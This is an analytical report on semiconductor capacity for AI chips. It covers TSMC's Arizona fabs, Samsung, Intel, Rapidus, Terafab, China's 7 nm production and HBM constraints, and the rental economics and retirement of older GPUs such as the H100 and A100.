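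TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* says TSMC's first Arizona fab took nearly five years to go from groundbreaking to production, compared with about two years in Taiwan. The Arizona figure seems to be counted from TSMC's announcement in May 2020, almost a year before construction began.

Several things slowed TSMC's Arizona fabs. Construction crews worked round the clock in Kumamoto, as they do in Taiwan, but American sites usually work fewer hours. In 2023 TSMC delayed the first Arizona fab because it couldn't find enough workers skilled enough to install the tools, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. Suppliers of chemicals and gases also had to set up nearby.

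Permits can delay the start of construction, but governments can speed up approval. TSMC had planned to start building its third Arizona fab later in 2025, and Wei said the company was talking to the US government about faster approval. TSMC broke ground that April, once it had an air permit, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab; Commerce Secretary visits Phoenix site* (2025).

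Companies partly chose the longest delays in the table. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC finished the second Arizona building in 2025, but its tools were not due to start arriving until the fourth quarter of 2026. In Taylor, Samsung held back equipment because it had too few customers. Intel postponed the opening of its Ohio fabs from 2025 to 2030 or later. These delays reflect weak demand and tight budgets more than slow construction, so a boom in orders could shorten them.

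Demand has already sped up TSMC's second Arizona fab. In January 2026, TSMC moved the fab's start from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had asked for chips sooner, Focus Taiwan reported. By October the target was the third quarter of 2027. TSMC gained only about a year, even though the building was finished.

Higher costs abroad are a smaller obstacle for TSMC than time. In October, its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that overseas fabs would lower TSMC's gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3–4 points over the next several years, according to 张. TSMC's results and forecast imply revenue of about $176 billion for 2026, so 2 points is about $3.5 billion, and 3–4 points would be $5–7 billion a year at the same revenue. TSMC can afford this with a gross margin of about 66%, as long as customers have no better supplier.

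The cost of opening new fabs makes the profits of TSMC's US subsidiary volatile. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) reports that the subsidiary earned NT$41 million in the third quarter of 2025, down from NT$4.2 billion in the second. Chen reported in July 2026 that the first fab was contributing to profits. Governments also subsidize new fabs. Germany, for example, is covering about half of the Dresden fab's €10 billion cost.

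### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. At a groundbreaking ceremony on 4 December 2026, President Trump gave the total as $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that the extra $100 billion was the sum it had announced in July (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). 凤凰网's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026) counts a research centre and 12 existing and planned chip and packaging plants, only one of which is making chips.

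| Plant | Node | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Installing tools | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction; tools due September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm or newer | Early construction | No date |
| Fifth fab | 2 nm or newer | Broke ground on 4 December | No date |
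| First packaging plant | – | Early construction | No date |
| Sixth fab, second packaging plant and at least four more plants | 2 nm or newer for the fabs | Announced | No date |

The third fab could open earlier than its official target. TSMC plans to start volume production at the second fab less than a year after the first tools go in. At the same pace, the third would start production in the second half of 2028. But it will be TSMC's first 2 nm fab outside Taiwan, so it may take longer.

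In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American business said that the yield in early production at the company's first Arizona fab was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. TSMC had already made chips on this node family for four years, so its engineers knew the process well. The result suggests that TSMC can move a mature process abroad without losing yield, but it is weak evidence of what yield a new process would have there.

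TSMC brings each node to Arizona years after Taiwan. It began volume production of 3 nm chips in Taiwan in late 2022, nearly five years before it plans to make them in Arizona. The gap for 2 nm will be about three to five years. The delay matters less for AI than for phones, because AI companies will still need a great deal of 3 nm capacity in 2027.

AI customers probably get only a small part of the first fab's output. TSMC originally planned it for 20,000 wafers a month and describes the output of the whole campus only as "tens of thousands" a month. Apple expects the fab to make more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If a wafer yields 500 to 700 working phone or watch chips, Apple needs about 12,000–17,000 wafers a month. That would leave 3,000–8,000 a month for everyone else, including for AMD's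 server processors and Nvidia's Blackwell, which TSMC began making there in 2025. If all of those wafers went to AI, they would supply enough AI chips for 0.7–1.7 gigawatts a year.

Most accelerator dies from Arizona still have to cross the Pacific for packaging. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) reports that TSMC had started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant by April 2026. Amkor is building one nearby, and as of 2025 it aimed to start production in early 2028.

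Taiwan will remain TSMC's main base even after this expansion. TSMC plans 13 new leading-edge and packaging plants there over the next several years and five or six abroad. According to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, TSMC aims to have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and newer in Arizona once it completes the fabs it had announced at the time. Rißka doubts in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* that it can reach this share, and reports that Wei told shareholders in June that American fabs could not supply all of TSMC's American customers even in the long run.

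TSMC's other overseas projects will add little for AI before 2029. Its second Kumamoto fab will make 3 nm chips, but only from 2028. The Dresden fab will make older chips for cars and industry. TSMC has also sent teams to assess sites in Texas.

### Samsung

Samsung is the only company besides TSMC that makes leading-edge chips in large numbers for outside customers. Its main advanced lines are in South Korea, where it has made 2 nm phone chips since late 2025. Its Texas fab might be finished in 2026 and should deliver its first chips in 2027, according to Rißka.

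Tesla, the best-known customer for Samsung's Texas fab, signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung in July 2025 that runs to 2033. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung will make Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, and that TSMC is also working on both. Tesla designed the chips mainly for its cars and robots, so these orders will add less to data-centre capacity than orders for data-centre chips would. Chiam and colleagues also say that Samsung has begun to supply Nvidia's data-centre business.

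Samsung doesn't publish its yields. Korean press reports in late 2025 put its 2 nm yield at 50–60%, apparently for phone chips. The yield on accelerator dies, which are far larger, would be lower. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the chance that a die has none is:

Yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Suppose a phone chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 60%. A die of 8 square centimetres, close to the largest that a standard EUV machine can print, works only if eight such areas are all free of defects. Its yield would be 0.6 to the power of 8, or less than 2%. A 70% yield on the large die would require a yield of about 96% on the phone chip.

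The real difference is smaller. Defects tend to cluster, and designers include spare circuits so they can switch off a faulty part and still sell the chip. They can also split an accelerator into smaller dies. At the same defect rate, a die of 2 square centimetres would have a yield of 36%. But more dies make packaging harder, which is a drawback when packaging is also scarce. A process good enough for phones may therefore need another year or two of improvement before it suits large AI chips.

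Samsung also has much less foundry capacity than its size suggests. Rißka points out that most of its fabs make memory and that it has been slow to expand the rest. When asked about predictions that Samsung would catch up within ten years, Wei replied, "Dream on." He noted that people had made the same prediction ten and twenty years earlier, though he is not a neutral source.

The memory boom could help or hurt Samsung's foundry. It gives Samsung plenty of money for new fabs, as an analyst pointed out on TSMC's July call. But Samsung's memory and foundry businesses compete for cleanrooms, engineers and EUV machines, and Samsung has good reason to favour memory while it is this profitable. That may not be a loss for AI compute, since HBM is at least as scarce as logic.

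### Intel

Intel's newest node, 18A, is roughly comparable to 2 nm and has been in production in Arizona since 2025. Intel uses most of the output for its own PC and server processors. In October 2025, its chief financial officer said yields were good enough to supply those products but not yet to earn a normal profit, and that yields would not reach the usual industry level until 2027.

Intel designed the next node, 14A, with outside customers in mind. In 2025 it warned that it might drop 14A if no large customer signed up. In January 2026 it expected customers to choose their suppliers between the second half of that year and the first half of 2027. Even a customer that signed up in late 2026 would be unlikely to get large volumes before 2029.

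Intel can help AI companies soonest with packaging. Its EMIB technology connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges set into the substrate, so it avoids the large interposer that CoWoS needs. Amazon and Google have begun to use EMIB for dies that TSMC makes. A customer therefore doesn't need to redraw its logic for another foundry, but it has to redesign the package and plan the connections between dies to suit EMIB.

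Intel also has political support. The US government has owned about a tenth of the company since August 2025, and Chiam and colleagues expect any customer that gives Intel work to earn goodwill in Washington. The prospect of goodwill may win Intel some small orders that it would not get on yield alone, but a company is unlikely to risk its main product for it.

### Rapidus and Terafab

Rapidus, a start-up backed by the Japanese government, is the clearest example of a company that built a fab quickly but has yet to prove its yield. It broke ground in Hokkaido in September 2023 and started a pilot line 19 months later, in April 2025. It licensed its 2 nm technology from IBM and plans volume production in 2027. But it has never made chips in volume, and the large AI companies have little reason to give it a flagship design until it has.

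Elon Musk's Terafab is still only a plan. Musk wants the Texas complex to make chips for Tesla and SpaceX, including those for cars, robots and AI data centres in space. Intel announced in April 2026 that it would take part, and Musk's team reportedly asked Samsung for help too. *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (박, 2026) reports that Musk intends to start with standard tools, modify them to process more wafers and build custom machines wherever there is a bottleneck.

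Speeding up tools is a sensible goal, but a newcomer would probably struggle to make EUV machines faster, because TSMC and ASML have already worked on that for years. Musk may have more success speeding up simpler steps, such as moving wafers between tools.

TSMC has discussed using part of Terafab, but it and Musk disagree about who would run it. Wei said in October that TSMC must operate any plant it takes part in. Musk had already written that "we will build and run the fab" and that TSMC could at most sublease part of it, according to ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026). 박 reports that some in the industry think chipmakers fear handing their know-how to a future competitor, though Wei did not mention this.

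If TSMC ran the fab, Terafab would in effect be a TSMC fab funded by Musk, and would have a much better chance of good yields. Either way, it is unlikely to produce many chips by 2028, because three years is fast for a first American fab and Terafab would need EUV machines that ASML's existing customers also want.

### Capacity in 2026 and 2028

The table shows estimated monthly capacity outside Taiwan at the end of 2026 and 2028. It covers the 5 nm family and newer processes, including Intel's 18A, and leaves out China. The companies publish few of these numbers, so most are rough estimates.

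| Site | Nodes | Wafers a month, end of 2026 | Wafers a month, end of 2028 | Gigawatts a year at the 2028 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | 20,000 | 20,000 | 4.4 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | 0 | 20,000 | 4.4 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second fab | 3 nm | 0 | 5,000 | 1.1 |
| Samsung, South Korea | 5 nm to 2 nm | 35,000 | 45,000 | 9.8 |
| Samsung, Texas | 2 nm | 0 | 20,000 | 4.4 |
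| Intel | 18A | 15,000 | 35,000 | 7.6 |
| Rapidus | 2 nm | Pilot line only | 10,000 | 2.2 |
| Terafab | Undecided | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 70,000 | 155,000 | About 34 |

The estimate for the second Arizona fab assumes that it will eventually make 30,000 wafers a month and will reach two-thirds of that by the end of 2028. The figure for Samsung in South Korea adds an allowance for 2 nm to Epoch AI's estimate that companies other than TSMC have about a tenth of the market at 3–5 nm, or roughly 27,500 wafers a month in 2025. Press reports about Samsung's plans for Texas range from about 16,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. Intel built its newest Arizona fab to make about 40,000 a month, but had equipped only part of it by the end of 2025.

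The true total for 2028 could easily be anywhere from 100,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, or 22–44 gigawatts a year. The conversion is:

Gigawatts a year = wafers a month × 12 ÷ 55,000

The figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt applies to Nvidia's Rubin chips at TSMC's 3 nm yields. It is only approximate for other nodes, because how much power a wafer's chips draw depends on their design. Per gigawatt, 4 nm chips also do less computing than 3 nm chips, and good 2 nm chips do more.

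AI companies will get far less than 34 gigawatts' worth of chips. If makers other than TSMC get 30% fewer working chips from each wafer, the total falls to about 27 gigawatts. If AI customers also get only 40% of the wafers, with the rest going to phones, PCs and cars, it falls to about 11. World production would reach about 46 gigawatts in 2028 if it grew at a constant percentage rate from 22 in 2026 to 95 in 2030, so fabs outside Taiwan would supply a little under a quarter of it.

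If Taiwan's fabs stopped at the end of 2028, governments and AI companies could try to claim the remaining wafers, but even the full 27 gigawatts would be well short of 46. Plants outside Taiwan would also have to package all the chips, which few are equipped to do. In the table, Samsung and Intel alone account for about 22 gigawatts before allowing for yield and 15 after. The lower figure is within Patel's range of 10–20 gigawatts without Taiwan.

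New fabs outside Taiwan won't necessarily raise the world total by as much as they produce. Every leading-edge fab needs EUV machines, and ASML can't make enough to meet demand, so a machine installed in Texas is unavailable to TSMC in Tainan. If the Texas fab has a lower yield, the same machine makes fewer working chips there. Rival fabs help most when they have cleanrooms ready for machines that TSMC has no room to install.

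### Will the shortage drive customers away from TSMC?

Chiam and colleagues argue that TSMC's technical lead is worth less to customers who can't get enough of its wafers, and that the shortage may push them to try other foundries. Samsung's contracts with Tesla and its work for Nvidia suggest that this has begun. TSMC seems to take the risk seriously. In October, Wei said the company did not intend to leave business to others, and it has broken with its usual practice by building more 3 nm fabs after the node had reached its planned capacity.

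Customers' reasons for staying with TSMC are time, yield and scale. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* argues that only TSMC can make AI accelerators in large numbers with the best yields, whether the customer is Nvidia or a cloud company with its own design. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that suppliers heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more explicitly than before in its October earnings call.

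The cost of a redesign is not the main obstacle for a large chip designer. Suppose that moving an accelerator to a second foundry costs $1 billion and that each chip sells for $40,000 (both figures are invented for illustration). A gigawatt can power about 350,000 Rubin-class GPUs, so a designer that could sell an extra gigawatt's worth would take in $14 billion and easily recover the redesign cost. A smaller company that expected to sell only 25,000 extra chips would take in $1 billion, which would cover the redesign but not the wafers and memory.

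A low yield is also easier to tolerate in a shortage. The logic silicon in an accelerator costs roughly $1,000 at TSMC's prices and yields. If another foundry's yield were half as good, the silicon would cost about $1,000 more per chip, which is little compared with the selling price. A customer would normally refuse to pay extra for a worse process, but when TSMC has no more wafers to sell, the customer's alternative is to sell fewer chips.

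Time is a bigger obstacle because spending more does little to shorten the move. If the move takes three to five years, as Wei's estimate implies, a company that chose a second foundry at the end of 2026 would first get large volumes between late 2029 and late 2031. It would have to commit engineers now, without knowing whether the shortage will last that long. If TSMC's new fabs had caught up with demand by then, the company would have a second version of its chip that it no longer needed.

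A designer would also have to secure extra HBM before a second foundry was worth the trouble.

Companies are therefore more likely to move parts of a product than a whole accelerator. Many AI chips now combine several dies, and not all of them need the most advanced process. AMD's MI400, for example, uses 2 nm for its main computing dies but 3 nm for the supporting dies. Another foundry could make supporting dies, networking chips or ordinary processors, where a slightly worse process matters less and smaller dies reduce the yield problem. Moving these would free TSMC wafers for the computing dies that are hardest to make elsewhere.

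## Could older manufacturing processes and older chips make up the difference?

Older processes and older chips will probably add little AI compute before 2030. Each year, TSMC's 7 nm lines might make chips with as much computing power as about 13 gigawatts of Rubin chips, but the 7 nm chips would need HBM that memory makers have already sold. Old AI chips stay useful for longer than many investors expected, but their owners are already running them, so they don't provide spare capacity.

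Making new AI chips at 7 nm would add to the world's compute without needing EUV machines for the logic. Keeping old chips in service needs no fab, but it only preserves compute that already exists.

### The case for 7 nm

In a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, Dwarkesh Patel asked why the industry couldn't go back to 7 nm if EUV machines ran short. He compared Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, with its B100, a 4 nm chip from the Blackwell generation. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second (312 teraflops) with 16-bit numbers, and the B100 performs a little over 1,000 trillion.

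That is only about a threefold gain, and some of it came from better design, which Nvidia could reuse in a new 7 nm chip. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that the world had about as much 7 nm capacity as 3 nm, around 150,000 wafers a month. He argued that even if each wafer did half as much computing, the 7 nm lines might add another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

Newer chips also perform better because they are bigger. The A100 has one large die and Blackwell has two, so a threefold gain per chip is only about 1.6-fold per die. That gain assumes the low end of Dylan Patel's range for Blackwell, 1,000 to 2,000 teraflops. The table uses the high end, which would double the gain.

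| Nvidia GPU | TSMC node | 16-bit teraflops | Power, with share of server and cooling | Computing per watt (A100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 312 | About 1 kW | 1 |
| H100 (2022) | 4 nm | 989 | 1.7 kW | 1.9 |
| Blackwell (2024) | 4 nm | About 2,000 | 2.1 kW | 3.1 |
| Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | About 5,000 | 2.9 kW | 5.6 |

The table understates progress for most AI work, because Nvidia now designs its chips for shorter numbers. It built the A100 for 16-bit numbers, Hopper for 8-bit and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them at once. A new 7 nm chip could use them too, as Dylan Patel acknowledged.

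### Does the node explain the gap?

Dylan Patel's main objection was that large AI models run on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spread a single model across 160 GPUs to serve its users. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second, between chips in the same rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. If each chip does less computing, a model needs more chips, and more of its data has to cross the slow links.

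As evidence, he compared Hopper and Blackwell running two Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Kimi K2.5, at 100 tokens (word fragments) a second per user. Blackwell performed about 20 times better, although it was only two or three times faster in raw operations.

But Hopper and Blackwell both use variants of TSMC's 5 nm node, as he pointed out, so the 20-fold gap comes from better design and networking rather than a newer node. If anything, this helps the case for 7 nm, because Nvidia achieved the gain without shrinking its transistors much.

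The figure also depends on the speed chosen for the test. Delays between chips matter more when a user wants quick answers than when a company runs jobs overnight. Software can matter almost as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Blackwell system produced nearly five times as many tokens with one program for running models as with another.

The objection still partly holds for 7 nm. Dylan Patel said that Nvidia could not reproduce some of Rubin's features on a 7 nm chip, even with a new design. A designer could put more dies in each package to keep data off the slow links between packages, but larger packages are harder to cool and to supply with data. Tesla's Dojo put 25 dies in a package the size of a wafer and had no room for HBM. It ran an older type of image-recognition model very well but ran the type of model behind today's chatbots poorly.

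He thought demand might become extreme enough for companies to return to 7 nm, but considered it unlikely.

### The same compute on 7 nm and 3 nm

Suppose Nvidia redesigned its Rubin GPU for 7 nm and wanted to match the computing power of one gigawatt of Rubins. TSMC's 3 nm process fits about 2.5 times as many transistors into the same area as its original 7 nm process. If speed falls in proportion to the number of transistors, each new GPU would deliver 2,000 teraflops, about the same as a Blackwell. It would have fewer transistors, but each transistor would use about twice as much energy, so assume the GPU draws as much power as a Rubin.

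| | Rubin on 3 nm | New design on 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 350,000 | 875,000 |
| Logic wafers | 55,000 | 140,000 |
| Power | 1 gigawatt | 2.5 gigawatts |
| HBM | 100 million GB | 100–250 million GB |
| Packaging wafers | 35,000 | 60,000–90,000 |
| EUV passes, including memory | 2 million | 0.8–2 million |

The packaging figures assume that a packaging wafer holds 10 Rubins, or 10 to 15 of the new GPUs depending on how much memory each carries. The lower HBM figure assumes that Nvidia gives each new GPU 40% as much memory as a Rubin, and the higher figure assumes that it gives each one as much as a Rubin.

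This design is optimistic because it assumes that everything in Rubin except its transistor density would carry over. Restarting A100 production would be much worse. Matching one gigawatt of Rubins would take 5.6 million A100s, which would draw 5.6 gigawatts and contain about 450 million GB of HBM.

Electricity is not the main obstacle. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra 1.5 gigawatts would cost about $1 billion a year, which is little compared with the $50 billion it costs to build a gigawatt of AI capacity. But the owner would also need more buildings and cooling for the additional GPUs.

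Memory is a bigger problem. An old process makes the logic easier to get but doesn't reduce the HBM needed for the same computing power. When HBM limits output, pairing it with the fastest logic available gives the most computing power. A Rubin has about 17 teraflops per gigabyte of HBM, compared with about 4 for the A100. Moving HBM from Rubins to slower chips would usually reduce the world's AI compute.

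Memory also limits how much 7 nm would help with a shortage of EUV machines. Chipmakers could make 7 nm logic with DUV alone, but DRAM makers need EUV too. If each 7 nm GPU carried as much memory as a Rubin, making the memory for all of them would take about 2 million EUV passes. A whole gigawatt of Rubins takes as many, so switching to 7 nm would not save any EUV passes.

If Dwarkesh Patel's guess of 150,000 wafers a month is right, 7 nm lines could make 1.8 million wafers a year. With the new design, GPUs made from those wafers would have as much computing power as about 13 gigawatts of Rubins, but would draw about 32 gigawatts of electricity. They would need at least 1.3 billion GB of HBM, about 30% of all HBM demand in 2026. TSMC would also have to take the lines from the customers who use them now.

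A 7 nm design started in late 2026 would probably not reach large volumes until about 2029, if Wei's estimate of two to three years to prepare a product also holds for that process. By then, TSMC's new 3 nm fabs should be opening, so a company would choose 7 nm only if it expected a long logic shortage and had already secured spare memory.

### China's 7 nm chips

China has had to try the 7 nm route because export controls stop ASML from selling EUV machines there. SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses DUV machines to make processors for Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Huawei's experience suggests that a company can make large numbers of AI logic dies without EUV, but memory then limits its output.

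SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay about that far behind through 2030.

SMIC's repeated DUV exposures have to line up precisely. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, ASML is not allowed to sell China machines that align layers to better than 1.5 nm, although its best machines achieve less than 1 nm. Hua Hong, the chipmaker that has reportedly started 7nm production, will probably make only small volumes at first.

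SMIC doesn't publish its yields. 3DTested estimates that half of SMIC's advanced capacity could supply more than 5 million Ascend chips even with a yield below 50%. Huawei's switch to smaller dies also suggests that yield is a problem. Its 910C chip has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400 square millimetres each.

If 40% of the larger dies work, about 58% of the smaller ones would work at the same defect rate. More of them also fit on each wafer, so SMIC would get about 2.5 times as many working dies per wafer, but each would have room for less computing.

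Estimates of China's capacity differ widely. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and newer at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, put the whole country's output below 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. The distinction between capacity and output probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

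Even the lower figure may be enough for Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. If 50% of the 950's dies and 40% of the 910C's dies work, and 20% of packages fail, Huawei needs only about 6,000 logic wafers a month. Huawei also needs SMIC's wafers for its phone chips, and other Chinese AI companies need them too, but the supply of logic wafers doesn't look like the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chip production.

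Its memory comes from several sources, and Epoch AI based its production estimate on what each could supply.

| Chip | Main source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory with lower bandwidth than HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled before export controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

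The estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high because it assumes that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, and the smaller XMC are already making enough HBM for 240,000 chips. But *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. Without those 240,000 chips, Huawei would produce about a seventh less computing power than Epoch AI expects.

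Rising prices are also evidence of a memory shortage. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 20–50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), as HBM became more expensive. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000 when it estimated that Nvidia's B300 gave 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 would give over six times as much if it still costs $40,000.

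Huawei has even asked some customers to find their own HBM for its next flagship chip, according to a report in The Information described in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). Smugglers attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to very weak processors, because American rules restrict packaged chips based on their processors. Workshops in China then heat the packages to remove the memory. A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of a unit of HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers, so it can't show how much memory reaches China this way.

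Huawei's 1.5 million chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much weaker. The Ascend 950DT runs 8-bit calculations at half the H100's speed, although it comes out four years later.

The process explains only part of this weakness. The B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 with 4-bit numbers, but its two dies have about twice the total area. The remaining gap of about 3.4 times comes from transistor density, clock speed, power and circuit design. A company with Nvidia's designers could do better on a similar process.

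Huawei partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascends across 16 racks, while a Blackwell rack links 72 GPUs. Each Ascend can send about 0.4 terabytes a second to the others, less than half of Blackwell's 0.9. A larger Huawei system will connect 8,192 chips, but they can't all communicate at full speed at once, so programmers must keep heavy traffic between nearby chips. This supports Dylan Patel's point that weaker chips make communication harder, though engineers can partly work around the problem.

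Software is another weakness. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Buyers still want Huawei's chips. In August, Liang reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026) that no 910Cs were left and that Chinese chips could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

The 950PR may be the most useful example for companies elsewhere. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's text. This stage needs a lot of calculation but less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. Epoch AI thinks the chip probably uses something like LPDDR, the memory in phones, and that this memory sits far enough from the logic that it doesn't need HBM-style packaging.

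A similar 7 nm chip from Nvidia or Google could avoid the shortages of 3 nm logic, HBM and advanced packaging. But ordinary DRAM is scarce too, and AI companies would still need chips with HBM to generate answers.

China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should improve. Epoch AI compared Nvidia's output with the chips Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. By 2028, Huawei's older manufacturing process would account for much more of the gap.

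In an optimistic case for 2030, Huawei could make chips equivalent to 12–18 million H100s, which is only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack two layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area, but the first Ascend chip to use this method is not due until 2030.

China's own lithography machines won't quickly change this. Dylan Patel expects China to make all the parts of a DUV machine by 2030 and perhaps 100 such machines a year, but not EUV machines in volume.

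### What old chips are worth

Many investors expected each new generation of Nvidia chips to make the previous one nearly worthless. Dylan Patel explained the reasoning using the H100, which made sense to rent for $2 an hour in 2024. If buyers could get as many newer chips as they wanted, the H100's rental price would fall to about $1 an hour in 2026, when Blackwell chips were plentiful, and $0.70 in 2027, when Rubin chips were.

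Buyers can't get enough newer chips, and better AI models have made the old ones more useful. Dylan Patel said that GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-4 and cheaper to run, so an H100 could produce more and better text than when it was new. This is why some AI labs were paying up to $2.40 an hour for H100s in March 2026, on two- to three-year contracts. Patel put the cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, including the chip, its share of the data centre and the electricity.

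Prices have mostly risen since. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports prices from Ornn, a compute trading platform. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares actual deals with advertised prices.

| Date | H100 price per hour | What it measures | Source |
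|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | $2.69 | Cloud rental | 정 |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Cloud rental | 정 |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Deals with smaller cloud companies | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price | EconoTimes |

The rows use different measures, so the drop from September to October may not be real. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) still recorded weekly price gains for the H100 and its successor, the H200, in late November.

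Higher chip rents don't necessarily mean AI is earning more. Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that H100 rents rose nearly 60% in a year, while Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value after their October peak. Some analysts thought tighter credit might explain the higher rents. Companies that can't borrow to buy new chips have to rent them, while cloud companies in the same position add less supply.

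Relative prices suggest that Blackwell's 20-fold advantage is unusual. In September, a B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $6.75 an hour on Ornn, about twice as much as an H100. A customer whose work ran 20 times faster on the B200 would pay far more than double, so H100s seem to be used mostly for work where the gap is smaller. SemiAnalysis found that H100s could still give the best value for some training. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also keep older GPUs useful.

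CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, has signed a contract for Nvidia A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. That will be nine years after Nvidia launched the A100, though CoreWeave's own chips may be newer than the first ones sold.

The contract is evidence against a claim by the investor Michael Burry. In November 2025, he accused the large cloud companies of overestimating how long GPUs would last, at five or six years, and so understating depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. CoreWeave profits when investors believe that GPUs last, but a signed contract is better evidence than a forecast. The contract doesn't show how long GPUs would stay profitable if new chips became plentiful.

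### When does power force a chip into retirement?

At current rents, an H100 earns far more than its electricity costs, so the power bill alone is no reason to retire it. The chip draws 1.7 kW, which costs about 14 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. October's rent of $2.74 an hour would have to fall by about 95% to match that. If repairs, staff and floor space raised the running cost to 40 cents an hour (an invented figure), rents could still fall by 85% before the owner lost money by keeping the chip on.

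A chip can become worth replacing much earlier if the data centre has no spare power. The owner then has to compare what old and new chips earn from the same electricity supply:

Replace when: old rent per kW < new rent per kW − cost of the new chips per kW

At Ornn's September prices, an H100 earned about $1.93 an hour per kilowatt and a B200 about $3.21. If new chips and servers cost $35 billion per gigawatt and last five years, they cost about $0.80 an hour per kilowatt. Subtracting that leaves $2.41 for the B200, a quarter more than the H100, before interest and the cost of the switch. Replacing old chips was therefore only modestly profitable even in a full data centre, and only for an owner who could get B200s.

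If H100 rents fell to $0.70 an hour, the chip would still earn five times its electricity cost, but only $0.41 per kilowatt, and many owners of full data centres would replace it. Limited power therefore leads owners to retire old chips when new chips are plentiful and data centres are full. In 2026, chips were scarcer than power, so most owners had reason to keep old chips running alongside new ones.

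Longer lives add little to the total while compute is growing quickly. If nobody retires any chips and growth is steady, the share from old chips is:

Share of compute from chips over n years old = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^n

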